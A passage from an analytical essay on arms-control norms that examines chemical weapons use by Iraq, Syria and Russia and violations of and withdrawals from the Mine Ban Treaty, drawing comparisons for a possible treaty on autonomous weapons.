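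The records also show a stronger motive, which was the Reagan administration's fear that Iran would win the war and threaten the Gulf's oil. When Reagan's envoy Donald Rumsfeld met Saddam Hussein in December 1983, the detailed notes of the meeting do not mention chemical weapons. Rumsfeld did raise them with Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, as one of several things that made it hard for the United States to help Iraq more.

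On 5 March 1984, the United States publicly condemned Iraq's use of gas. It also tightened export controls and stopped a shipment of 22,000 pounds of a chemical that Iraq could have used to make weapons. American diplomats reported that the condemnation had "stunned" the Iraqis. But Washington then worked to limit the damage to relations with Iraq. Cables published by Byrne (2003) in *Saddam Hussein* show officials assuring Iraq that the United States would keep trying to prevent an Iranian victory.

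At the UN, the American delegation had instructions to seek a motion of "no decision" on Iran's draft resolution against Iraq. On 29 March an Iraqi diplomat, Nizar Hamdoon, told the State Department that Iraq wanted a statement from the Security Council's president that named no country, rather than a resolution. The Council issued such a statement the next day. An American official noted that it contained "all three elements Hamdoon wanted". In November the United States and Iraq restored diplomatic relations.

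The United States kept helping Iraq after the UN had named it as a user of chemical weapons. According to the journalist Shane Harris in The World's *US Role in Chemical Attacks During the Iran-Iraq War* (2013), the United States decided late in 1987 to give Iraq critical intelligence on Iran, knowing that Saddam would respond with chemical weapons. Iraq suffered embarrassment and had some trouble buying chemicals, but it kept the support it needed to fight, so the violation in effect went unpunished.

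### Did impunity make Iraq escalate?

In November 1986, CIA analysts doubted that Iraq would give up chemical weapons, "because the political costs of continued CW use have been so small". Their explanation is close to the erosion argument, and Iraq did keep using the weapons. But the analysts were inferring Iraq's motives without access to Saddam's reasoning.

According to a State Department paper, Iraq stopped using gas after an American protest in November 1983 and resumed in February 1984. If the protest caused the pause, even mild pressure had some effect. However, Iraq used gas mainly to stop Iranian offensives, and Iran launched a major one that February, so Iraq may have had less reason to use gas in the months between.

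Military need explains much of what Iraq did. Iraq began its chemical weapons programme two years before its first mustard attack, so it wanted the weapons before any of its own attacks had gone unpunished. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Saddam believed chemical weapons had halted Iranian ground offensives.

Growing supply could account for most of the later increase in chemical weapons use. Iraq used almost two-thirds of its chemical weapons in the last 18 months of the war, at a monthly rate more than four times that of the preceding three and a half years. Its declared mustard output rose more than threefold between the same periods, and it was also expanding sarin production. During the war, Iraq used agent as fast as it could make it. Even if it had feared no penalty in 1984, it would have had too little gas to fight as it did in 1988.

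But that supply depended on foreign governments' tolerance. Iraq made its mustard gas from imported thiodiglycol. In 1986 its mustard plant shut down for lack of another chemical, thionyl chloride. In 1987, when export controls threatened its supply of thionyl chloride, Iraq switched to phosphorus trichloride, which it had begun importing as early as 1984. The CIA thought in 1986 that Western controls had slowed the programme and raised its costs but came too late to stop it. A strict embargo in 1983, before Iraq had built up its stocks and plants, might have achieved more.

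A tape from the late 1980s, which Human Rights Watch later published, also provides some direct evidence that an Iraqi leader expected no penalty. On it, Ali Hassan al-Majid, who directed the campaign against Iraq's Kurds, says he will kill them with chemical weapons and scoffs at the idea that the international community would object. Military need explains attacks on Kurdish villagers less well than it explains attacks on advancing infantry.

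Iraq's behaviour after the war with Iran also suggests that fear of retaliation influenced its use of chemical weapons. In 1991 it had chemical bombs and missile warheads ready but did not use them against the American-led coalition, which could have retaliated with overwhelming force. That March it used nerve agent against Shia rebels, who could not retaliate in that way. The comparison is imperfect because coalition troops had protective equipment and the ground war lasted only about four days.

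Impunity probably did not cause Iraq to start using gas, but it helped Iraq to continue and to widen its targets. In September 1988, when the US Senate voted for economic sanctions over the attacks on the Kurds, Iraq's industry minister raged about it for an hour and a half to representatives of the American company Bechtel. The bill never became law, but his reaction suggests that threatening such sanctions earlier might have influenced Iraq.

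### Iran's response and the wider effects

In March 1984, a UN official warned American diplomats that Iran might make and use chemical weapons if the world did not condemn Iraq. Days later, Iran's ambassador said Iran could produce them. Iran later declared that it had made 24 tonnes of mustard agents in 1987 and 1988 but had never put them into weapons. Iranian shells and bombs filled with mustard gas, found in Libya in 2011 and 2012, contradict that denial. Iran had apparently traded them for naval mines, missiles or both.

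Whether Iran used gas in battle is less certain. Iraqi intelligence recorded six Iranian mustard attacks between April 1987 and May 1988, but no independent investigation has confirmed any of them.

Iran's chemical weapons programme is evidence that one violation can lead to another, but Iran probably started it in self-defence. According to both Iraqi and American records, the programme began in 1983, before the Security Council had responded to Iraq's attacks. The Council's weak response therefore cannot have caused the programme, though a firmer one might have persuaded Iran to end it.

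The CIA worried in 1986 that chemical weapons might return to ordinary arsenals and that governments might come to see using them as politically acceptable. More states in the Middle East were acquiring the weapons, but Iraq's attacks did not lead to widespread chemical warfare.

### The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention

The political scientist Richard Price argues from this history that norms can survive violation. He accepts that governments largely ignored Iraq's attacks, but notes that they then greatly strengthened the ban. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 130 states signed in Paris in January 1993, members may not make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons. They may not reserve a right to retaliate with them, and the OPCW inspects their declared stocks and factories. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Norm Enforcement* (2014), Chelsea German credits the treaty with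 the stronger response to sarin attacks in Syria.

Revulsion at Iraq's attacks helped produce the Chemical Weapons Convention. In January 1989, less than a year after Halabja, 149 states met in Paris, reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol and called for a complete ban. But negotiators in Geneva had been discussing a ban since before Iraq's first mustard attack. The end of the Cold War also made the United States and the Soviet Union willing to accept inspections and destroy their own huge stocks. Without that change, the attacks might have led only to more condemnations.

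Iraq's case is good evidence that an unpunished violation need not destroy a norm, and may even lead to a stronger one. It is less encouraging for military AI, because the two largest owners of chemical weapons had decided they could do without them, whereas the United States and Russia both resist binding limits on autonomous weapons. The stronger rule, the Chemical Weapons Convention, also came too late to restrain Iraq, which joined only in 2009, under a different government.

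## Chemical weapons in Syria and Ukraine

Iraq met much the same weak response throughout its war with Iran, so we can't tell from its case what a stronger response would have achieved. The response to Syria changed over time. Bashar al-Assad's government used chemical weapons for more than five years, and other states threatened it, took away much of its arsenal, investigated it, bombed it and suspended its vote at the OPCW. Comparing the number of attacks before and after each step gives a rough test of whether punishment mattered.

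Syria joined the Geneva Protocol in 1968, although the Protocol's drafters had wars between states in mind. In October 2013 it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also covers civil wars. From then on, every chemical attack by the Syrian government clearly broke a rule that Syria had formally accepted. The government denied using the weapons, but never disputed the ban itself or claimed an exception to it. Its defence therefore fits neither validity contestation nor applicatory contestation very well.

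### From the red line to the disarmament deal

On 20 August 2012, President Barack Obama said the United States would treat the movement or use of chemical weapons in Syria as crossing a "red line". The first recorded attack came four months later, in Homs. By June 2013, the White House had concluded that Assad's forces had used sarin several times on a small scale. It promised the rebels more support but did not use force.

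On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The US government put the death toll at 1,429, but other counts were lower. UN inspectors had arrived in Damascus only days before to investigate earlier attacks. In 2017, Richard Price suggested in Good Authority, a political science site, that Assad might have taken the lack of response to those earlier attacks as permission. The timing is consistent with this, but Price had no direct evidence of what Assad was thinking.

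Obama said that the United States should strike, then asked Congress for approval, which seemed unlikely to be granted. Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Syria could avoid an attack by giving up its arsenal, and Russia took up the idea. The two powers agreed on terms on 14 September. Syria accepted them because of Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The Security Council endorsed the deal and promised to impose measures if Syria used chemical weapons again. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of which went abroad for destruction.

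The deal was a real loss for Syria. *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons*, from the American think tank FPRI, points out that Syria's arsenal had served to deter Israel. Price argues that the deal removed far more chemical weapons than bombing could have. However, it punished nobody for Ghouta and left Syria with hidden stocks and plenty of chlorine.

### The shift to chlorine

In April 2014, rebels in Hama province tried to cut the highway between Damascus and Aleppo. Government helicopters responded by dropping chlorine on towns that supported the rebels, at least 43 times in three months. Chlorine is a choking agent that armies used in the First World War, but it also purifies drinking water, so no disarmament deal could remove it from Syria. It is cheap, easy to store and much less deadly than sarin. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019), a study for the Global Public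 Policy Institute in Berlin, reports that medical workers and rescuers counted 188 deaths directly from chlorine and more than 5,000 injuries. It adds that the low death tolls made attacks less likely to reach international headlines.

The Syrian government seems to have used chlorine more to punish civilians than to win battles. Schneider and Lütkefend found 58 chlorine attacks by government forces during a rebel offensive in Idlib province in 2015, only three of which hit contested areas. Helicopters kept bombing the same kind of town as the front moved away, so the average target went from 1.25 settlements behind the front line in March to 3.8 by June. Iraq had used gas mainly to stop Iranian infantry, whereas Syria used it alongside sieges and ordinary bombs to make life in rebel areas unbearable.

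The Security Council condemned the use of chlorine on 6 March 2015 and threatened measures if it continued. Ten days later, helicopters dropped chlorine on the town of Sarmin in Idlib, and the Council imposed no measures.

### Counting attacks before and after each response

GPPi's researchers collected 498 reports of chemical attacks from doctors, rescuers, monitoring groups, journalists and international investigators. They dismissed 162 and accepted 336, grading each by the strength of the evidence. The lowest accepted grade required one highly reliable source or two independent secondary ones. The highest required either confirmation by an international body or three highly reliable independent sources. By May 2020, the researchers had reviewed 519 reports and accepted 349 (Lütkefend and Schneider, *Methodology*, 2020). They generally count munitions that land within 1,000 metres and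 two hours of each other as one attack. If details are missing, they merge possible attacks into one, which lowers the total.

Schneider and Lütkefend attribute about 98% of the 336 attacks to the government and the rest to the Islamic State group. About 90% came after the Ghouta attack, but reporting before August 2013 was patchy, so the early totals are probably too low. The German foreign ministry helped pay for the study, and much of the evidence comes from groups working in rebel areas.

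The study's annex gives a date for each of the 336 attacks. The table counts those by the government.

| Period | Response at the start of the period | Attacks | Average per month | Attacks identified as sarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 August 2012 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 August 2012 – 20 August 2013 | Obama's red line | 33 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 21 August – 13 September 2013 | Threat of US strikes after Ghouta | 4, including Ghouta | – | 2 |
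| 14 September 2013 – 31 March 2014 | Disarmament deal | 6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 April 2014 – 6 April 2017 | Investigations and condemnation | 244 | 6.7 | 7 |
| 7 April 2017 – 7 April 2018 | US missile strike | 41 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 14 April 2018 – January 2019 | US, British and French strikes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The red line did not prevent the first attacks, but it probably did not provoke them either. The government was escalating its use of force generally in 2012. It began regular air raids on cities that spring, and in August it dropped its first barrel bombs, which are drums packed with explosives and scrap metal.

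There were far fewer attacks in the months after the disarmament deal. The annex lists none between 28 August and 23 December 2013, and five of the next six have only the lowest accepted grade of evidence. The threat of American strikes was still recent, and OPCW inspectors were in the country to remove the declared stocks. But the government also had less reason to use gas, because the rebels' Hama offensive had not yet started.

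From April 2014 the attacks came in waves that coincided with the major battles in Hama in 2014, Idlib in 2015 and Aleppo in 2016. This suggests that military events largely determined when the government used chlorine. The lack of punishment may explain why it felt free to do so each time.

On 4 April 2017, a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun, a town in Idlib, and killed more than 80 people. Three days later, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase the aircraft had flown from. The American strike does not seem to have reduced the use of chlorine. Chemical attacks by the government fell from 62 in the twelve months before the strike to 40 in the twelve months after it, or from 41 to 21 if the weakest grade of evidence is left out. But 33 of the 62 earlier attacks were in Aleppo province, where the rebels had lost their last part of Aleppo city in December 2016.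 Outside the province, the number of attacks rose from 29 to 39.

The strike may have stopped the use of sarin. Three of the attacks in the two weeks before it involved sarin, and the annex lists no sarin attacks afterwards. The evidence is thin, though, because sarin attacks had already become rare. Nearly 22 months passed between a reported sarin attack in February 2015 and the next ones in December 2016, with no strike to explain the gap.

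On 7 April 2018, a helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma, the last rebel-held town in Ghouta, and killed at least 43 people. A week later, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three government sites. No further attacks appear in the annex, which runs to January 2019. Schneider and Lütkefend conclude that the 2017 and 2018 strikes restored deterrence, first against sarin and then against chlorine.

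Their conclusion leaves out much else that changed. Douma surrendered on 8 April, the day after the attack and six days before the missiles landed. A member of the town's negotiating committee told the researchers that people feared another attack and saw no "international deterrent". Chlorine had helped the government get the surrender it wanted, and the government no longer had a rebel enclave near the capital to attack.

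The Idlib offensive of April 2019 to March 2020 is better evidence for deterrence. The Syrian government had bombed the province with chlorine 58 times in a few months of 2015, but the United States accused it of only one chlorine attack during this offensive, at Kabana in neighbouring Latakia. The allied strikes of 2018 are a plausible reason for the restraint. Assad may also have had less need for chlorine, because he was winning by 2019, after losing in 2015, and had Russian aircraft to do much of the bombing.

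The counts fit a modest version of the erosion argument. The government used chemical weapons most often when it faced only investigations and condemnation, and least often after a credible threat of force or an allied attack. Each of these responses coincided with a change in the war, so the counts can't show how much each response contributed. They do suggest that Syria adjusted to what others would punish. After Ghouta, it could keep using gas with the least risk of punishment by choosing a weaker one.

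### How investigators named the users

Chemical attacks in Syria were easier to trace than most violations of the laws of war. Only the government and its allies flew helicopters, so a chlorine cylinder dropped from one pointed to the government. On 4 February 2018, a civilian warning network recorded a helicopter with the call sign "Alpha 253" taking off at 9.02 p.m. and then dropping chlorine on Saraqib. The munitions also closely resembled the government's ordinary barrel bombs in design. Chemists could compare impurities in sarin samples with those in the stock that Syria had handed over.

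Confirming chemical attacks in Syria proved easier than giving investigators the authority to say who was responsible. The UN mission confirmed the use of sarin at Ghouta within a month but had no mandate to name the user. Neither did the OPCW's fact-finding mission, set up in April 2014 to investigate the use of chlorine. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's vote, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible. In 2016 the mechanism attributed three chlorine attacks to Syrian forces, and in October 2017 it attributed the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun to the Syrian government. Russia rejected the findings and vetoed the mechanism's renewal, and the mandate ended on 17 November 2017.

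In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to let its staff take over the job of identifying users of chemical weapons in Syria. No state has a veto in the OPCW, because a two-thirds majority can decide matters of substance. Since Syria refused to cooperate, the resulting Investigation and Identification Team had no access to the sites and relied on interviews, samples, satellite images and munition remnants.

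| Attack attributed to the government | Finding | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes, April 2014 | August 2016, joint investigation | 28 months | Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions in February 2017 |
| Sarmin, March 2015 | August 2016, joint investigation | 17 months | The same veto |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | October 2017, joint investigation | Almost 7 months | Russia ended the joint investigation |
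| Latamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | April 2020, OPCW team | 3 years | OPCW demands in July 2020, then suspension |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | April 2021, OPCW team | 38 months | Suspension nine days later |
| Douma, April 2018 | January 2023, OPCW team | Almost 5 years | OPCW members recommended export limits in November 2023 |

The missile strikes came before any of these findings. Relying on their own intelligence, the United States struck three days after Khan Shaykhun and the three allies struck a week after Douma. This made the punishment fast, but it also allowed Russia to say that nobody had proved anything. The slower findings were still useful, because without them a majority of OPCW members might not have agreed to suspend Syria.

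### Suspension and the fall of Assad

In July 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 states, told Syria to declare the weapons and sites behind the Latamenah attacks. Syria did not comply. In April 2021, France proposed suspending Syria's "rights and privileges" on behalf of 46 countries. The motion passed by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. Russia, China and Iran voted against it. Syria lost its vote in the OPCW's governing bodies, the first such penalty for any member, according to Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

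The suspension can't have caused the fall in attacks, since they had largely stopped three years earlier. It also failed to make Assad's government reveal its remaining weapons. The suspension was to last until Syria revealed them, under the terms recalled in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), and it was still in force when rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024.

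The new government has cooperated. On 9 July 2026, the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal from Qatar and 66 other states (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition*). The OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances" (AFP, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria*, 2026). In August, its teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Syria's state news agency reported that the destruction of the first chemical missile followed in November (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

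The 2013 deal removed most of Syria's known arsenal, but these discoveries show that the government kept bombs and at least one missile through years of inspections. Assad fled to Russia, out of reach of the French judges who have sought his arrest over Ghouta. He faced real but bearable consequences for the chemical attacks, and lost power because of a military defeat that had other causes.

### Toxic chemicals in the war in Ukraine

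The main allegations in Ukraine concern weaker chemicals than sarin. In May 2024, the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, another choking agent from the First World War, along with tear gas. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that such attacks had become widespread. By then, Ukraine had counted about 9,000 incidents since 2022, and the Dutch linked at least three deaths to them. According to these accounts, Russian troops use the chemicals to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of trenches and shoot or shell them in the open.

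The OPCW has confirmed much less. In May 2024 it said that neither side had provided enough evidence for its accusations. It then sent experts at Ukraine's request, and in November 2024 they reported finding the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench in Dnipropetrovsk region. Two more reports, in February and June 2025, also confirmed CS. None of the three reports confirmed chloropicrin. They also did not identify who had used the CS, because Ukraine had asked for technical help, not an investigation into who was responsible.

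The Chemical Weapons Convention, which both countries have joined, clearly bans tear gas as a method of warfare, though police may use it against rioters. Still, many people find it hard to see tear gas as a chemical weapon. Some years before Russia's full-scale invasion, E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* warned that such agents could quietly erode the ban, because states that want to protect it tend to avoid the awkward cases. The alleged routine use of tear gas in trenches is that sort of case.

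Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them, but neither side questions the ban. Russia planned to present evidence at the OPCW in November 2026 and hopes the organisation's experts will visit in 2027, according to *Следствие везли*, an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia (Fenin, 2026).

The penalties have been small next to those Russia already faces for the invasion. The United States, Britain and the European Union sanctioned Russian military units, officials and companies that they linked to the chemicals. In December 2024, Ukraine killed the head of Russia's chemical defence troops with a bomb in Moscow, a day after charging him with ordering the use of banned chemicals. OPCW members have also kept Russia off the Executive Council. On 24 November 2026, Russia failed to win a seat for the fourth time in a row, with 46 votes, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте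 поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). Poland received 117 votes and Estonia 111, according to Ukrainian diplomats cited by UNN.

Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that states with shared military and political interests now hold more than a third of the council's seats (Telyashev, 2026, *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*). Losing the vote plainly annoyed Russia, but there is no sign that it changed what Russian soldiers do. The Dutch and German services described chemical weapons use as increasing after Russia lost its seat in 2023. The votes also reflect anger about the invasion as a whole, so they are a poor measure of support for the chemical ban alone.

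### Whether use has spread

In the more than ten years since Syria's first attacks, investigators or governments have accused only three other states of using chemical weapons: North Korea, Russia and Sudan. Two of the cases were attempts to kill individuals. In 2017, assassins killed the half-brother of North Korea's leader with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport, and in 2018, a Russian nerve agent, Novichok, poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. The United States concluded in 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons the year before, which Sudan denied. Russia is also accused of using them in Ukraine.

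The Syrian, Russian and North Korean cases, which FPRI treats as proof that the norm is eroding fast, show that some governments are willing to break it. FPRI does not show that any of them acted because Syria had escaped punishment, and North Korea has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Price wrote in 2017 that there was no "stampede of would-be violators", and there still isn't one. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had expected chemical warfare to return.

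Russia is the most worrying example of how unpunished violations might encourage later ones. It spent years protecting Syria from UN penalties, so it knew how little a violator with a powerful ally had to fear from the Security Council. That may have made its commanders more willing to use banned chemicals in Ukraine, but they might have used them anyway, since tear gas is easy to get and works against soldiers in trenches.

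## Landmine use and withdrawals from the ban treaty

Unlike the chemical weapons ban, the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty has no inspectors and no organisation that can suspend members, so it is a better guide to how a treaty on military AI might fare. Its supporters also negotiated it outside the UN's consensus rule, as Løvold now recommends for autonomous weapons. Talks on mines under the CCW had produced only modest limits because the heaviest users had to agree. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later and sign a complete ban, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). In December 1997, 122 countries signed.

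### A ban without inspectors

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. It is a crude autonomous weapon, since nobody chooses the victim when it explodes. Members of the ban treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer such mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten. The treaty allows no reservations.

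Treaty members largely police themselves. They report each year on their stocks and minefields, and they must make violations a crime at home, though more than 50 have not passed adequate laws. Greece missed its March 2008 deadline for destroying its stockpile, still has mines, and has faced no obvious consequences.

Under Article 8 of the treaty, a government that suspects another member of breaking the treaty can send it a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General. The accused government has 28 days to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to the members' next meeting, or to a special one if a third of them agree. A majority can then send up to nine experts to investigate for up to two weeks, even if the accused government objects. Afterwards the members can recommend remedies, but they cannot suspend or fine anyone.

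This procedure went unused for more than a decade. In 2010, Landmine Monitor reported that members had felt "no need" to invoke it, although Türkiye was then investigating allegations that its forces had laid mines the year before.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, publishes the annual *Landmine Monitor*. Its researchers gather public information on each country's laws, stocks, minefields and casualties. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes this work as the treaty's de facto monitoring regime, but not "a formal inspection regime". The researchers do not report from war zones and cannot demand access to barracks or borders.

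### Fewer users, then more

The norm grew stronger for about two decades after 1997. Fifteen governments probably used antipersonnel mines in 1999, but only two, Myanmar and Russia, did between 2007 and 2009, according to Landmine Monitor (2009). Landmine Monitor (2010) and Landmine Monitor (2018) each found only one government still laying them. The count then rose to four (Myanmar, Russia, Iran and North Korea) in Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2024). The 2025 edition added Ukraine, and the 2026 edition found new use by the same five, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Ukraine is the only treaty member among them.

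Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. That was 10% more than in 2024, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), and the highest total since 2020. At least 1,955 of the victims died (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026)). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll partly to new use and production. But the total is a poor measure of current violations. Casualties in Syria, for example, rose by more than half, to 1,602, largely because civilians were returning to areas where fighting took place years before. Annual casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines are a better measure, and they tripled to 1,540 between 2020 and 2024.

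In its best years, the treaty seems to have restrained some states that never joined it. China, Morocco and Azerbaijan, for instance, began voting for the annual UN resolution that supports the treaty. The 2010 edition of Landmine Monitor attributes such changes to stigma. It probably also helped that several civil wars ended in those years and that members destroyed more than 55 million mines they might otherwise have used or sold.

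The United States never joined the treaty, partly because it wanted to keep the option of using mines in Korea, yet after the 1991 Gulf War it used antipersonnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It stopped exporting them in October 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have started its restraint, but it did influence later policy. In June 2022, the Biden administration adopted a voluntary policy of not helping anyone, except on the Korean Peninsula, do what the treaty prohibits. That policy lasted until an ally seemed to need the mines. On 20 November 2024, the same administration announced that it was giving antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty, and it announced a second transfer on 2 December. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the 2022 limits.

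### Violations in Angola, Yemen and Cambodia

Angola signed the treaty in December 1997 but kept laying mines until April 2002, when the government made peace with the UNITA rebels. Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* reports that the government later acknowledged this. Because Angola had signed but not ratified, it had a weaker duty than full members, which was to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. Laying new mines plainly violated that duty. Human Rights Watch recorded that one minister cited Angola's signature when asking for more demining aid, and that soon afterwards another said Angola could not ratify Article 1, which contains the ban. In the city of Luena alone, mine victims rose from 103 in 1998 to 185 in 1999.

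Angola drew criticism for the violation but faced few other consequences. Demining and related work there still received $17.4 million in 2000, according to Human Rights Watch. Two other signatories, Burundi and Sudan, probably laid mines in the same years (Human Rights Watch, 2000), but both were fighting civil wars and had reason to do so without Angola's example. Angola ratified the treaty after its own war ended and became a full member on 1 January 2003, according to Landmine Monitor. In 2024 it disposed of the last 511 mines it had kept for training. Angola thus came to comply with the ban after openly violating it for more than four years without punishment.

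Yemen was a full party to the ban treaty in 2011, when forces loyal to President Ali Abdullah Saleh laid mines at Bani Jarmooz, near Sanaa, during the uprising against him. In November 2013, the government that replaced Saleh's admitted the violation and promised to investigate. The admission was easier for the new government because the blame fell on the old one. Civil war then disrupted the investigation, and Houthi forces later laid mines on a much larger scale. The timing fits the argument that unpunished violations erode a norm, but the Houthis were fighting for control of the country and probably would have used mines anyway.

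The 2025 accusations against Cambodia show how the treaty works when the accused government denies them. On 16 July, three Thai soldiers patrolling near the disputed border set off a mine. A week later, a soldier lost a leg to another mine, and several days of fighting between the two countries followed. On 24 July, Thailand asked the UN Secretary-General to seek clarification from Cambodia under Article 8. It sent more evidence in August and briefed 40 diplomats in Geneva. Cambodia's reply reached the Secretary-General in October, nearly three months after Thailand's first letter.

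Cambodia said the mines were old and lay on its own side of the border. A British mine expert who had worked in Cambodia examined pictures of them and judged that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. When Cambodia suggested that floods and erosion could make old mines look new, the expert replied that floodwater could not clean mines and "then bury them tidily again". But nobody independent had inspected the sites. According to ABC News's summary, the 2026 Landmine Monitor attributes the mines on that border only to "unconfirmed actors".

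Thailand acted without waiting for a finding. It kept the border closed, citing Cambodia's lack of cooperation on mine clearance as one of its reasons. On 10 November 2025 it suspended a peace agreement after a mine wounded two more soldiers, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). Cambodia therefore faced consequences, but they came from the victim rather than the treaty's other members.

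### Five governments leave

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Two weeks later, Finland announced that it also planned to leave. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more options for the future.

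A member may leave the treaty on six months' notice, unless it is at war when the notice runs out. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. These five were the first countries to complete a withdrawal. Finland, Lithuania and Poland had said they would start making mines, and by November 2026 Poland and Finland planned to produce millions, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026).

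The UN Secretary-General said he was "gravely concerned", and at least 22 members expressed similar worries, but the International Campaign to Ban Landmines called the public reaction "relatively muted". No government is known to have penalized the five withdrawing states, and a penalty would have been hard to justify because they had broken no rule.

### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only after the war ends. On 18 July 2025, it notified the UN that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty until its war with Russia ended. According to Global Rift, Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines has given the aggressor an "asymmetric advantage".

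Ukraine bases its legal case on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine says it had relied on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. It argues that the invasion removed the basis on which it had accepted the ban.

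The International Campaign to Ban Landmines rejects Ukraine's claim that it can suspend the treaty. It reads Article 73 of the Vienna Convention as excluding such claims during armed conflict, and it notes that Ukraine joined a treaty that applies in all circumstances, knowing that it allowed no exceptions. The second point is stronger because antipersonnel mines are weapons of war, and the rule against leaving during a war would mean little if a member could suspend the whole treaty instead. Global Rift reports that Canada and the UN also say the treaty does not allow suspension.

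Ukraine had probably broken the treaty well before it tried to suspend it. Its forces reportedly fired rockets carrying antipersonnel mines into and around the Russian-occupied city of Izium in 2022, and Ukraine's investigation into those reports was still open in 2025. UN News (2025) describes signs of further use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones. In June 2025 Ukraine still told other treaty members that it was complying. It is unclear how many mines Ukraine has used, while Russia has laid at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine across huge areas of the country.

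Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) calls Ukraine's mine use and its attempted suspension of the ban treaty grave breaches. Other governments have done little about either. The United States supplied Ukraine with mines, and donors gave Ukraine $252.4 million for mine action in 2024, more than they gave any other country. Cutting that aid would have harmed farmers and children more than the army.

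### What weakened the treaty

The treaty may have declined because members learned from earlier violations that breaking the ban had few consequences, or because Russia, which never joined, frightened its neighbours into wanting mines again.

The timing and location of the withdrawals mostly support the second explanation. No member left during the treaty's first 25 years, despite what happened in Angola, Yemen and Greece. The first five countries to leave all border Russia, and they would probably have been more scattered if tolerated violations had been the main cause. They justified leaving by citing Russia and Belarus, not violations by other members.

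Fear of Russia does not fully explain the withdrawals. In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the Finnish Defence Forces still said that antipersonnel mines were not a "critical and necessary capability". In January 2024, the commander of Latvia's armed forces said there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems". Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country had no current need to leave the treaty, three months before the defence ministers recommended leaving. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty.

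That winter, Donald Trump returned to office and European governments began to doubt that the United States would defend them. The United States had also just sent mines to Ukraine. On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the separate treaty against cluster munitions. These events may have made leaving the mine treaty look more acceptable, but the ministers publicly cited defence reasons, so there is no direct evidence that precedent influenced them.

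The two explanations also overlap, because most states think the norm against mines applies to Russia too. Russia has faced no significant penalty for using mines beyond the sanctions it already faces over its invasion of Ukraine. Finland and Poland feared an invasion whichever weapons Russia used, so punishing Russia for its mines would probably not have kept them in the treaty, and unpunished violations were at most a secondary cause of the withdrawals.

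A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia refused to join could leave its members in Finland's position. Large UN majorities in favor of the treaty would not be much reassurance that its members would stay. In December 2024, a record 173 states voted for the resolution supporting the Mine Ban Treaty, with only Russia against. The five countries that soon left the treaty had all voted for the resolution.

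### Leaving compared with breaking the rule

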